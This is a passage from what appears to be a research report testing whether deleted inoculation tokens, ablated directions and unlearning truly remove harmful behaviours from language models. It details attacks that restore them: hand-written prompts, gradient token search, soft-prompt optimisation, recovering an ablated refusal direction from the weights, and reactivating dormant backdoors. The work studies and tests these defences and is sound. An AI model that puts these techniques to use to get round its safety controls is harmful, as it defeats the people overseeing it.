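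A separate test used 21 typed prompts and scored the models' advice within each task. The prompts included the English label, four translations, descriptions of the trait, malicious personas and strings that look like the token. The next table shows how much more dangerous each model's advice was than the base model's when both received the prompt that was most effective on that model. For the art task, the score measures how unpopular the stated taste is. In the table, "English label" means stratified inoculation with the same clean examples as NIP, which makes the comparison fairer.

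| Task | English label | NIP |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.46 / 0.23 / 0.51 | −0.03 / 0.00 / −0.03 |
| Finance | 0.50 / 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.02 / −0.05 / 0.01 |
| Medical | 0.42 / 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.12 / 0.27 / 0.13 |
| Unpopular taste in art | 0.16 / 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.13 / 0.03 / 0.07 |

No prompt made the NIP models noticeably more dangerous than the base model on sports or finance. Some prompts did make them more dangerous on medical advice, especially Gemma, though the effect was smaller than with the English label. On art, a malicious persona affected Qwen about equally regardless of how it had been inoculated.

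Comparing with the base model can hide a partial recovery. If a prompt openly asks for bad advice, the base model may also give some, so subtracting its score removes most of the difference. But the base model's dangerous answers can be so absurd that nobody would follow them. Africa and Holmes therefore recounted, including only answers that were both dangerous and believable. By this measure, the NIP models on Qwen and OLMo stayed within 4 percentage points of the base model under their most effective prompts for sports and finance. On Gemma, a prompt describing a coach who dislikes safety rules raised the share of such sports answers by 37 points. The worst prompts for the English-label models raised it by 35 to 84 points. NIP still did better overall, but its apparent lack of recovery for Gemma on sports depends on how one scores the answers.

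Both sets of figures exclude three other prompts that ask for role-play. On OLMo, these prompts made every fine-tuned model more dangerous than the base model on sports and medical advice, regardless of whether or how it had been inoculated.

Results on the remaining tasks vary. Models trained to game a stated metric had trigger rates of at most 3.4% after NIP, compared with up to 14.7% after stratified inoculation. Typed descriptions of hard-coding test answers still brought that behaviour back in Qwen and Gemma. On harassment, the label is itself an instruction to be rude, and typing it gave scores of 41 to 54 out of 100 with NIP, compared with 25 to 26 with stratified inoculation.

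### Why an untypeable token is not enough

Africa and Holmes tested whether any new token would protect a model as well as NIP's own, simply because users cannot type it. They ran the whole NIP procedure with two tokens that had not been trained on matched pairs. One kept the embedding of the word "thing", which is the starting point for NIP's own token, and the other had a random vector of ordinary length.

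Typing the English label rarely triggers the behaviour for either token. Averaged over the three models on sports and finance, the trigger rate was 2.0% for the copied token and 1.8% for NIP. A different word does recover the copied token's behaviour, however. On Qwen's sports task, typing "thing" raised danger by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.52 from restoring the token. Gemma's results were similar. Deleting the copied row did little because a nearly identical row stayed in the table under an ordinary word. On the NIP models, every variant of "thing" left danger no more than 0.01 above the base model's level.

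The random token has no such close match in the vocabulary, but typing the letter z still raised danger on Qwen by 0.27. With the same letter, the NIP model was 0.24 below the base model. On the hard-coding task, strings that resembled the token restored 25 to 79 percentage points of the behaviour. The random token did better on Gemma, where it nearly matched the trained one.

Measurements inside the model suggest that the letter z and a random vector share a form the model learned to recognise: a system prompt one token long. Africa and Holmes compared how far different system prompts shifted the internal state. A typical random typed token reproduced 77% to 100% of the shift from the copied token and 45% to 98% of the shift from the random-vector token, but only 12% to 40% of the shift from the trained token. The untrained tokens had little content for the fine-tuning to use, so much of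 what the model learned to recognise was this form, which anyone can type.

Training the model to understand an English label does not stop users from triggering the behaviour by typing that label either. When the team trained it on the label's meaning with the same matched pairs, the average trigger rate rose from 17.9% to 25.7%.

The word used to initialise the token also affects whether typed text can bring the behaviour back. When the token started as a copy of "dangerous" instead of "thing", the English label's trigger rate on Gemma rose to 23%, and one typed prompt brought Qwen's danger score to 0.55. A developer who picks a descriptive starting word, which seems a natural choice, may leave the token too close to ordinary English.

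### How close typed text comes to the token

Africa and Holmes argue that typed text cannot reach the internal state that NIP's token produces. To test this, they put the token back and recorded the model's state at the end of the prompt, averaged over the middle third of the layers and over eight requests. They then recorded the states for about 1,040 typed system prompts, most of them random single tokens. The rest included the model's own synonyms for the token and most of the hand-written prompts above, among them the role-play requests.

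They use two measures. Isolation compares the token's distance from typed text with the usual gap between typed prompts:

isolation = (distance from z to the nearest typed state) / (median distance from a typed state to its nearest typed neighbour)

Here z is the state under the token. If typed states usually lay 2 units from their nearest neighbour and z lay 16 units from the nearest typed state, isolation would be 16/2 = 8.

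Extent measures how far typed text can push the model in the token's direction:

extent = max over typed states s of [(s − s₀)·p] / [(z − s₀)·p]

where s₀ is the state with no system prompt and p is the direction of the shift from s₀ to z, after removing the two directions along which typed states vary most. An extent of 100% means that some typed prompt goes as far along p as the token does. It could still be far from z in other directions.

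In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any point lies some distance outside a cloud of other points. To get a fair baseline, the team therefore repeated both measurements with each typed prompt in the token's place. The last column shows the 95th percentile of isolation and the 5th percentile of extent for these prompts.

| Model, sports task | NIP token | Token copied from "thing" | Typed stand-ins |
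|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7.9, 31% | 1.3, 83% | 1.7, 98% |
| Gemma | 2.7, 77% | 0.7, 128% | 1.9, 92% |
| OLMo | 22.4, 47% | 0.2, 110% | 2.1, 111% |

The trained token stood apart from typed text on both measures in all 12 runs on sports and finance. The harmful fine-tuning under the label created this separation, which training on matched pairs had not produced by itself. Before that fine-tuning, on the frozen base model, typed text went at least as far along p as the token did, and on Gemma and OLMo the token's state lay among the typed ones.

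These distances help explain why "thing" and z worked on the control models and failed on the NIP models. They are weaker evidence that no text can reach the token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, but the sample contains about a thousand, mostly one token long.

They also don't rank the models by safety. OLMo's token is by far the most isolated, yet OLMo was the only model on which a further test, using strings that the model treats as similar to the token, brought the behaviour back. The team chose these strings using the model's output scores, internal states and embedding table. They had lost the files for the original token, so they used a replacement trained in the same way. On OLMo's sports task, two plain requests for bad answers raised danger by 0.04 and 0.13, and a role-play request raised it by 0.17.

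Separation does not guarantee resistance to typed prompts on other tasks either. On sycophancy, the token's state was well separated, but the model agreed with wrong answers without any label. On harassment, the token was not separated on Qwen or Gemma. Africa and Holmes conclude that separation is necessary for resisting typed prompts but not sufficient. The necessity claim is based on only a few tasks, and the measurements cover only one route, through the token's own region. A prompt could bring out the behaviour another way without coming near z.

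### Searching for prompts with gradients

An attacker with the weights can look for such a prompt automatically. Africa and Holmes used a published method, greedy coordinate gradient search, which repeatedly swaps single tokens in a prompt and uses the model's gradients to guess which swaps will help. The search tried to maximise

log p(start of a reckless answer) − log p(start of its safe rewrite)

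summed over several requests. This is close to the margin M of the previous section, except that the attacker now changes the prompt. The search could use only printable tokens, and each prompt had to turn back into the same tokens when typed. Finding the prompt takes access to a model's weights, but anyone can type it afterwards.

The team ran the search separately against the base model, the English-label model and the NIP model, again with the replacement token. They then tried all three prompts on each model. The table shows the highest share of dangerous and believable answers that any of the three prompts produced.

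| Model and task | Base model | English label | NIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, finance | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Gemma, sports | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

On Gemma the behaviour came back almost as strongly as with an English label, and on OLMo about half as strongly. The prompts alone do not account for this, because the figures for the base models were low. The base models wrote dangerous answers under some of these prompts, with average danger scores above 0.9 for Gemma on both tasks, but these were rarely believable. The fine-tuned models often gave short, reckless advice in the style of their training data.

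The search failed against NIP in Qwen, but the sports result is weak evidence of resistance. The search reached only 21.5% on the English-label model, even though a hand-written prompt had raised that model's share of such answers by at least 35 points. Since it missed an attack known to work there, it could easily have missed an unknown one against NIP. The finance result is more convincing because the search worked well against the English label and still failed against NIP.

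All 18 prompts openly ask for wrong or misleading advice, mixed with unreadable fragments. None moved the model's state closer to the one the token produces than the closest ordinary typed prompt did. On Gemma's sports task, the prompt found against NIP moved the state 84% of the way along p, while one plain typed request moved it 89%. The behaviour returned without the prompts imitating the token, because fine-tuning had left the model able to write reckless advice and a well-chosen request could bring it out.

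An attacker may not need the NIP model's own weights. On Gemma, prompts found by searching against the English-label model produced dangerous and believable answers from the NIP model 44% of the time on sports and 41% on finance. But the two models had the same base and harmful training data, and an outsider would need a similar model to search against.

Africa and Holmes expect that an ordinary input filter could catch these prompts because they are so odd and explicit. The search objective rewarded only the reckless answer, so it did not penalise either quality. An attacker facing a filter could add a penalty for flagged prompts, which would make the search harder, but these experiments do not measure how much harder.

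## Can someone with the weights compute a replacement embedding?

Someone with the weights can probably compute a replacement embedding, although no one seems to have published a test on a model with a deleted inoculation token. Africa and Holmes limited their gradient search to vectors from the embedding table, because users had to be able to type the result. An attacker who runs the model on their own hardware can feed in any vector. Many inputs may then produce the behaviour, and the attacker does not need to find the deleted row itself.

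### Optimising a soft prompt

Suppose an attacker has N requests, x₁ to x_N, and a target answer yᵢ for each. The soft prompt is V = (v₁, …, v_k), k vectors that each have as many entries as a token embedding. The attacker looks for the vectors that minimise

L(V) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ, V)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability of the target answer once the model has read the request and the vectors. The loss L falls as the target answers become more likely. Gradient descent repeats the step

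V ← V − α ∇L(V)

where ∇L(V) is the gradient with respect to the vectors and α is the step size. The weights stay fixed throughout. If embeddings have 5,120 entries, the attacker adjusts 5,120 numbers per vector, while a rank-32 LoRA update has 64 times as many for a single square matrix.

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of gradient descent that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. The attack places the vectors after the request, adjusts them all at once and sets no limit on their size. On chat models that refuse harmful requests, it took nine steps on average to get a reply that began by agreeing. The paper reports that this was about 10,000 times faster than comparable searches over typed tokens, which have to swap whole tokens instead of adjusting vectors gradually.

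A toy model shows why the replacement embedding need not resemble the deleted one. Suppose embeddings have only two entries, and the rest of the model multiplies the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then adds the products. The model shows the behaviour if the sum is above 4.

| Vector | Source | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | Deleted row | 5.0 | Yes |
| (1, 0) | Typeable token | 0.6 | No |
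| (0, 1) | Typeable token | 0.8 | No |
| (2, 1) | Typeable token | 2.0 | No |
| (5, 2) | Free vector | 4.6 | Yes |

Deleting (3, 4) stops an attacker who can only type, because no token that can still be typed scores more than half the threshold of 4. Someone with the weights can still use the vector (5, 2), which differs from the deleted row in both entries. Any other vector that scores above 4 also works, and these vectors fill half of the plane.

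The attacker can find one of these vectors without having seen the deleted row. The gradient of the score is (0.6, 0.8) everywhere. Moving 2.5 units in that direction from the typeable token (2, 1) leads to (3.5, 3), which scores 4.5. Deleting a token's row does not change the weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the developer would have to change them to prevent this. For example, if both were zero, every vector would score zero.

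Real models are harder to search. Their response to a vector isn't linear, so the gradient at the starting point may be close to zero or point the wrong way. Most of them also rescale the internal state in every layer, which limits what an attacker gains from vectors of very large magnitude. But the attacker can adjust thousands of entries instead of two, and can add more vectors.

The deleted row is one input vector that works for NIP. The 20-token typed prompts that restored reckless advice on Gemma and OLMo also count as soft prompts, because any typed prompt is a series of input vectors. It is not known whether gradient descent would find a substitute on Qwen, where the typed search failed, or how much of the behaviour it would restore on any of the three models.

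### Starting near the deleted row

An ordinary token may be a good place for an attacker to start the search. Africa and Holmes measured where their trained rows ended up in the embedding table. On OLMo, the rows stayed close to "thing", the word they started from, with a cosine of 0.75 to 0.80 (1 would mean the same direction). They were closer to a real token than 94% to 98% of ordinary tokens are to their nearest neighbour. Yet OLMo's token produced the most isolated internal state of the three models.

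The isolation therefore comes from the layers, not the row's position. It was absent in the first layer that Africa and Holmes sampled, emerged between 15% and 40% of the way through the model, and peaked around the middle. A random row lay further from the vocabulary than any trained row, but the state it produced was at the edge of those produced by typed text. So on OLMo, an attacker who starts from the embedding of "thing" may need to move it only a short distance, even though no typed text in the sample came near the state that the token produces.

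*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) shows that small shifts in token embeddings can measurably change a model's output. The method shifts a prompt's embeddings until the model's continuation becomes less toxic. The shifts were small enough that converting the embeddings back to tokens gave exactly the original prompt in every trial. The method finds a direction by trying random shifts, and on GPT-2 it needed about three rounds on average. Its purpose is defensive, but an attacker could shift embeddings in the same way.

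For some other designs, an attacker might not need gradient descent. Lee and colleagues initialise their token's embedding on Qwen as the average of the embeddings of 14 existing special tokens, and on Llama and Phi as the average for eight biology words, such as "virus" and "toxin". They then train at learning rates of three to ten millionths, which probably leaves the embedding fairly close to where it began. If someone released such a model with that embedding deleted, an attacker could compute the starting average from the remaining embeddings and try that first. Lee and colleagues designed the method for hosted models and say that an open release would need further defences.

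The reserved token in the *Don't Inoculate Everything* pilot is even easier to find, because its row stays in the embedding table. An attacker with the weights could try each reserved token in turn.

### Soft prompts against unlearned models

Research on unlearning offers the closest published tests of such an attack.

Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of their 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. The researchers optimised soft prompts to make the unlearned model start with an agreeable opening, then let it continue. The opening contained no information about the books, so any right answers had to come from the weights. With one or five vectors shared by all the questions, the right answer appeared for 30.9% of the questions. When the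 researchers fitted the vectors on a quarter of the questions and tested on the rest, the best result was 28.6%.

However, the comparison with the original model unfairly favours the attack. The attack got credit for a question if the right keyword appeared in any of many replies, including some decoded from the model's middle layers, whereas the 34.5% and 3.6% refer to single replies. The best attack scored 25.5% using only the last layer, which is less than the 27.8% reached by sampling 100 replies per question from the unlearned model without a soft prompt. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but weak evidence that an attacker needed a soft prompt to reach it.

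Fewer vectors worked better. With 20 shared vectors and the last layer alone, the score fell to 16.4%. Vectors fitted to a single question did worse than shared ones. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both effects to overfitting, because an optimiser with more freedom can better force the opening without improving what follows. This is encouraging for someone who wants to replace a control token, since the original embedding was a single vector.

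They found something similar on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the invented facts, which it could not have learned anywhere else, then used two methods to unlearn 1% of them. This time they optimised the soft prompts only to make the model say "Sure, the answer is". The overlap between the model's words and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.26–0.28 without an attack to 0.49–0.54 with one, and reached 0.52 on held-out questions. But word overlap is a loose measure, because a reply in the expected form will share some words with the correct answer even if it gets the fact wrong.

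Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, got much weaker results. They edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong answers about either the sports of 16 or 64 athletes or 16 or 64 general facts. They then fitted a soft prompt to recover the original answers for half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half, averaging the results over four such prompts. In most cases, accuracy on the held-out half stayed near chance, or the attack worked about equally well regardless of which part of the model they had edited.

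The exception was Gemma-2-9B on the athletes. The soft prompts recovered over 60% of the held-out sports after edits to the components with the greatest measured effect on the output, but under 40% after edits to the earlier layers that look up an athlete's sport. Guessing among the three sports would give about 33%.

Guo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's original sport from the model's internal state. After edits to the output-related components, the classifiers identified the sport almost perfectly from the early layers. They recovered much less after edits to the lookup layers. This fits the results on Gemma-2-9B, where the soft-prompt attack worked best when the original fact was still present inside the model. But the classifiers showed the same pattern on models where the attack failed, so leftover knowledge was not enough for this attack to succeed.

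### Why the design of the attack matters

A soft prompt can also make a model produce an answer it never learned. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised vectors towards the exact answer to each question and counted how many were needed. On TOFU, the average was 3.07 vectors for a Llama-2 model that had not been trained on the invented authors, 2.95 for the model fine-tuned on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 for seven unlearned versions. None of the differences was statistically significant. With more optimisation steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

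They then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have stored. A single vector could make the model produce 150 of them, and ten vectors more than 400. Some searches stalled and had to start again from new random tokens, but no string took more than ten restarts.

| Experiment | What the vectors aim for | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The exact answer | The same answer | Succeeds even on models that never learned it |
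| Schwinn and colleagues | An opening without the answer | The answer that follows | Partial recovery, also on held-out questions |
| Guo and colleagues | The original answers to half the facts | The original answers to the other half | Little recovery, with one exception |

Only the last two designs give much evidence about what the weights contain, because in them the attacker does not supply the answer that the experiment scores. Their results differ for several reasons. Schwinn and colleagues gave the model many attempts per question, while Guo and colleagues measured accuracy against chance. The edits also differed, because Guo and colleagues gave each fact its own false replacement, and one soft prompt had to undo all of them. That prompt was trained on half of the 16 facts, which is only eight examples. If one vector can hold 150 random characters, it can easily hold the sports of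 eight athletes, so the optimiser can succeed without finding a more general route to the original facts.

A deleted control token resembles the cases where soft prompts did well. Its embedding switched on a whole kind of behaviour, including for requests the model had never seen, and the developer deleted it without overwriting individual answers. An attacker therefore needs to restore one general behaviour rather than many separate facts.

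Refusal is a disposition of this kind, and a soft prompt that overcomes it on some instructions generalises well to others. Schwinn and colleagues fitted one soft prompt on 130 harmful instructions and tested it on the rest of the set, which was three times as large. On Llama-2-7B, it got past refusal for 93.6% of the test instructions after 90 steps. Fine-tuning the model for 50 steps reached 88.8%, and the soft prompt matched that after 30 steps with less memory. The replies were also fluent, with lower perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) than replies without the attack. But the main measure of success was the absence of stock refusal phrases, and the team did not check whether the replies were correct. This test would be too lenient for reckless advice, where what matters is whether someone might follow it.

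### Counting vectors as a distance

The number of vectors an attack needs can also serve as a measurement. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, defines the conditional distance between a model and a behaviour as

C(M, D, T) = min{n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T}

M is the model and D is a set of examples of the behaviour. L(M, D, n) is the loss on such examples with an optimised soft prompt of n vectors, and T is the loss that counts as success. If one vector is enough to reach T, the behaviour is close to what the model already does. There may be no input that produces the behaviour if no number of vectors is enough. When there is no natural choice of T, Nordby looks for the point at which adding vectors stops lowering the loss.

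The simplest test was to make small Pythia models repeat a string over and over. The table shows the loss for two model sizes.

| Vectors | One-token string, 70M model | Nine-token string, 70M model | One-token string, 410M model | Nine-token string, 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 19.8 | 15.46 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 0.158 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 0.0003 | 1.82 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0023 |

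Repeating one token is close for both models, and closer for the larger one. Repeating nine tokens is further away. As a check, Nordby also optimised soft prompts for predicting ordinary text, the only task the models had been trained on. Even 64 vectors barely improved the predictions, so a soft prompt does not make a model better at everything.

In another test, Nordby tried to undo fine-tuning by optimising soft prompts to make a chat fine-tuned version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, predict general web text again. The loss fell from 2.334 to 2.296 with 16 vectors and to 2.294 with 64, so 16 vectors were enough for nearly all of the available reduction.

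By Nordby's definition, an NIP model is at most one vector away from its hidden behaviour. If the threshold T is the loss that the model reaches with its token restored, the deleted row is a soft prompt of length one that meets it. Deleting the row changes what people can type but not this distance.

A measured distance could still be larger than the true one, because it depends on what the optimiser finds. Nordby's training was unstable for five-token strings. With 16 vectors, the larger model had a loss of 1.40 on these, compared with 0.557 on nine-token strings. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a behaviour is far away. Short distances also need careful interpretation, because Chen and colleagues could make a model produce random characters with one vector. Nordby measured the losses on examples held out from the soft prompt's training, which rules out plain memorisation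 of this kind.

### Erased images and dormant backdoors

The same kind of attack has a longer history with text-to-image models, which also look up an embedding for each token of the prompt. Textual inversion, a technique from 2022, freezes the image generator and learns the embedding of one new word from a few example images. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to models from which developers had erased a concept, such as an artist's style. For all seven erasure methods they examined, they found word embeddings that brought erased concepts back without any change to the weights.

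This is close to replacing a deleted token, since a learned vector makes the model generate the concept when its name no longer can. But it is weaker evidence that the model still stored the concept, because the vector is learned from example images, and textual inversion was designed to teach generators objects they had never seen. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024), Rusanovsky and colleagues instead searched for the random noise from which the generator starts, and found noise that led erased models to high-quality images of the erased concepts. By their measure of likelihood, this noise overlapped with the noise behind ordinary images, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an artefact of unusual inputs.

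Backdoors in language models are an even closer parallel. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model behind a secret trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger is in the same position as an attacker who lacks the deleted token. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) observe in *BEEAR* that different triggers shift a model's internal state in fairly uniform ways. They optimise one perturbation of that state, shared across prompts, until the model shows the unwanted behaviour, then train the model to behave safely despite the perturbation. This reduced the success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted during training from human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a backdoor that made a model write insecure code.

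The perturbation must have had much in common with the real triggers, or training against it would not have disabled them. *PromptFix*, by Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), does something similar at the input. It optimises one set of soft tokens to imitate the unknown trigger and another to counteract it, without changing the model's parameters.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) studies models that no longer responded to the original trigger after a backdoor defence. A small optimised change to the trigger made the backdoor work again, and the paper concludes that the defences had left the backdoors dormant. The attacker in the paper has the advantage of knowing the original trigger, unlike someone with only an NIP model. But that attacker also has to work with weights that the defences changed to disable the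 backdoor, while deleting a token's row leaves the weights that respond to it unchanged.

Given these results, a developer might also be able to strengthen NIP by searching for substitute embeddings before release and training the model to give safe answers when it receives them, as BEEAR does with its perturbations. This would make NIP less simple, and might also prevent the developer from restoring the behaviour for trusted users.

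### What to expect from an attack on NIP

Africa and Holmes tested only prompt-based attacks, and they expect that stronger attacks with access to the weights would probably succeed. Evidence from other models supports this expectation, but it remains an inference. For the search, attackers could use the reckless advice on sports, finance and medicine from the NIP experiments, which came from an earlier study, or write a few dozen examples of their own.

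An attacker is most likely to succeed on Gemma and OLMo, where they could start from the vectors of a typed prompt that already works and improve them. Success is less certain on Qwen, where the typed search failed. A search that starts from ordinary tokens could stall before it reaches the token's region, but the attacker can restart it as often as they like and can also succeed without reaching that region.

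If the search succeeded, the attacker would still need to compare the inoculated model with its base model, because the vectors might have created the behaviour instead of uncovering it.

Some kinds of control can resist soft prompts. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model whose control signals enter through a separate encoder. The part of the model that writes text can read these signals but cannot change them. The model largely kept following the signals when an adversary optimised soft prompts to push against them. The same attack defeated control by prompts or by changes to activations in comparable models.

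This protection depends on the attacker being limited to text input. Someone running the weights could replace the control signals directly. NIP has no separate channel anyway. Its token enters through the same embeddings as ordinary text, and a soft prompt controls those embeddings.

An attacker needs a way to feed vectors into the model to use a replacement vector. Nordby points out that ordinary deployments don't provide one, and a service that accepts only text or token IDs would be enough to block the attack. The vectors also have no text equivalent, so someone who finds a replacement on their own copy of the model can't share it with users of a hosted copy the way they could share a typed prompt. They can share it with anyone else who has the weights, as a file of about 10 kilobytes.

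## What does projecting out a direction guarantee?

If a developer has ablated a direction instead of deleting a token, an attacker with the weights has no missing embedding row to replace. The projection guarantees only that the internal state has no component along r. The developer probably wants a stronger guarantee, either that the information r carried is gone or that the behaviour is. Neither follows from the projection, so each needs a separate test.

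### Estimating the direction

The usual estimate is a difference of means, as Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. If μ₁ is the average state on prompts that show the behaviour and μ₀ is the average on prompts that don't, then

d = μ₁ − μ₀,  r = d / ‖d‖

If states had only two entries and the averages were μ₁ = (4, 5) and μ₀ = (1, 1), d would be (3, 4), with length 5, and r would be (0.6, 0.8).

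Arditi and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose among the candidates from different layers and positions. They excluded candidates that failed to cause refusal when added to harmless prompts, candidates that noticeably changed the output on harmless prompts when ablated, and candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the words that begin a refusal. From the rest, they chose the one whose ablation reduced refusal most.

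Estimating the direction takes little data. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) recomputed a refusal direction 100 times from 32 prompts of each kind, and these directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the one from the full set. For a different behaviour, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compared directions fitted on two halves of the data. The cosine between the halves was 0.82 for the difference of means and 0.29 for a regression-based method, though both methods separated test items about equally well.

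Projecting out the less accurate vector, which has a cosine of 0.96 with the full difference, still leaves √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 of the full difference's length.

### Writing the ablation into the weights

Take a matrix W that writes to the two-entry state, with r as above:

W = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

rᵀW = (0.6·2 + 0.8·1, 0.6·1 + 0.8·3) = (2, 3)

W' = W − r(rᵀW) = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] − [[1.2, 1.8], [1.6, 2.4]] = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]]

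For the input (1, 0), W outputs its first column, (2, 1). Ablating r from that output gives (0.8, −0.6), which is the first column of W', so the run-time hook and the weight edit give the same result. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLPs in each layer, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* applies this edit to every expert's matrix, using the same r.

An attacker can recover r from the edited matrix W' by solving for the vector x that gives xᵀW' = (0, 0). If W had full row rank, meaning that no nonzero vector gave zero before the edit, r is the only solution apart from its length and sign. If W had lower rank, r is one of several solutions. The attacker could then compare the edited matrices to look for r, since the developer removed the same r from all of them.

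An attacker cannot work out the missing pair (2, 3) from W' alone, because other matrices give the same W'. For example, [[5, −1.4], [5, −0.2]] does, though its rᵀW is (7, −1). An attacker who knows the pair can recover W exactly by adding the rank-one matrix r(2, 3) to W'. In a matrix with 5,120 rows, the missing numbers amount to about 0.02% of the total. An attacker might be able to guess them well from a close relative of the model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, or find them by training.

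The attacker may not need the numbers, because the matrices that read from the state still respond to r. The attacker can instead add a multiple of r to the state. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) note in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that Arditi and colleagues did this after ablating refusal, and the refusals came back. This repair is cruder because it adds the same amount on every prompt. In the example, the original outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) had components of 2 and 3 along r. Adding 2.5r after the edit would give both a component of 2.5. The behaviour might then appear on prompts where the original model wouldn't have shown it.

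### From repeated projection to LEACE

Researchers who study concept erasure test whether a classifier can still predict a property from a vector after the vector has been edited. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the direction it used, and repeats both steps on what is left. One round is usually not enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same property.

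They tested it on word vectors. Before the edit, a linear classifier was 100% accurate at separating words associated with men from words associated with women. After 10 rounds its accuracy was 54.4%, and after 35 it was 49.3%, which is about chance. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7%.

However, a single projection can match the linear protection from 35 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) achieved this in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* by projecting out the difference between the two group means.

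Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues published the theory behind this result a year later, in *LEACE* (2023). They define a set of vectors as linearly guarding a property if no linear predictor b + a·x has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. This includes the logistic loss, which is usually used to train such classifiers. They prove that the definition is met exactly when the mean vector is the same for every value of the property.

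One half of the proof shows that, for a convex loss, a linear predictor cannot beat a constant if the group means are equal. The predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean, so equal means give every group the same average prediction. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at that average prediction, so always predicting that value does at least as well.

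In the two-entry example, projecting out r maps both (4, 5) and (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). A developer who ablates a difference of means therefore gets the full linear guarantee in one step, for the layer and data used to compute the means. INLP needed many rounds because a classifier's direction generally differs from the difference of means.

Many edits make the means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For two groups, its formula comes to

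x' = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Like ablation, LEACE subtracts a multiple of d, but it uses the correlations between entries to decide how much. On a task with 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

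### Readers, data and layers outside the guarantee

The theorem covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one entry of the state is 0 on ordinary prompts, and is +1 or −1 equally often on prompts that show the behaviour. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss gives this entry a weight of 0. But the entry's absolute value, which a small neural network can compute, separates the two groups perfectly.

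After 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier scored at chance, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that others will fail. The MLPs that read a language model's state are also nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

New data can also break the guarantee. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, used LEACE to erase attributes from four image models' vectors for photographs of faces. They measured how often a reader ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear reader scored exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear readers averaged 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the image model. The linear scores reflect a small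 estimation error, but the networks scored high enough to show that most of the information was still in the vectors.

That estimation error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. Developers often fit activation directions on a few hundred prompts in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the difference that remains on new prompts could be large.

The guarantee can also fail within subgroups of the fitting data. He and colleagues erased information about whether a chest tube was present from vectors of chest X-rays. In the data, tubes are associated with collapsed lungs because they are common in patients with that condition. Even when LEACE was fitted on the same vectors they later attacked, a linear reader given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. They prove that when two properties are associated, no edit can make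 one linearly unreadable both overall and within each group while keeping the other linearly readable. Similarly, a behaviour that is unreadable across a mixed set of prompts may remain readable among prompts on one topic.

In language models, editing one layer also changes the states that later layers compute, so Belrose and colleagues warn that projections fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when combined. They fit the projections in order, each on states that the earlier edits have already changed. Arditi and colleagues instead take one direction from one layer and remove it everywhere. If the group means at another layer differ along some other direction, even a linear classifier can still use that difference to tell the groups apart.

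### Why plain projection can break a model

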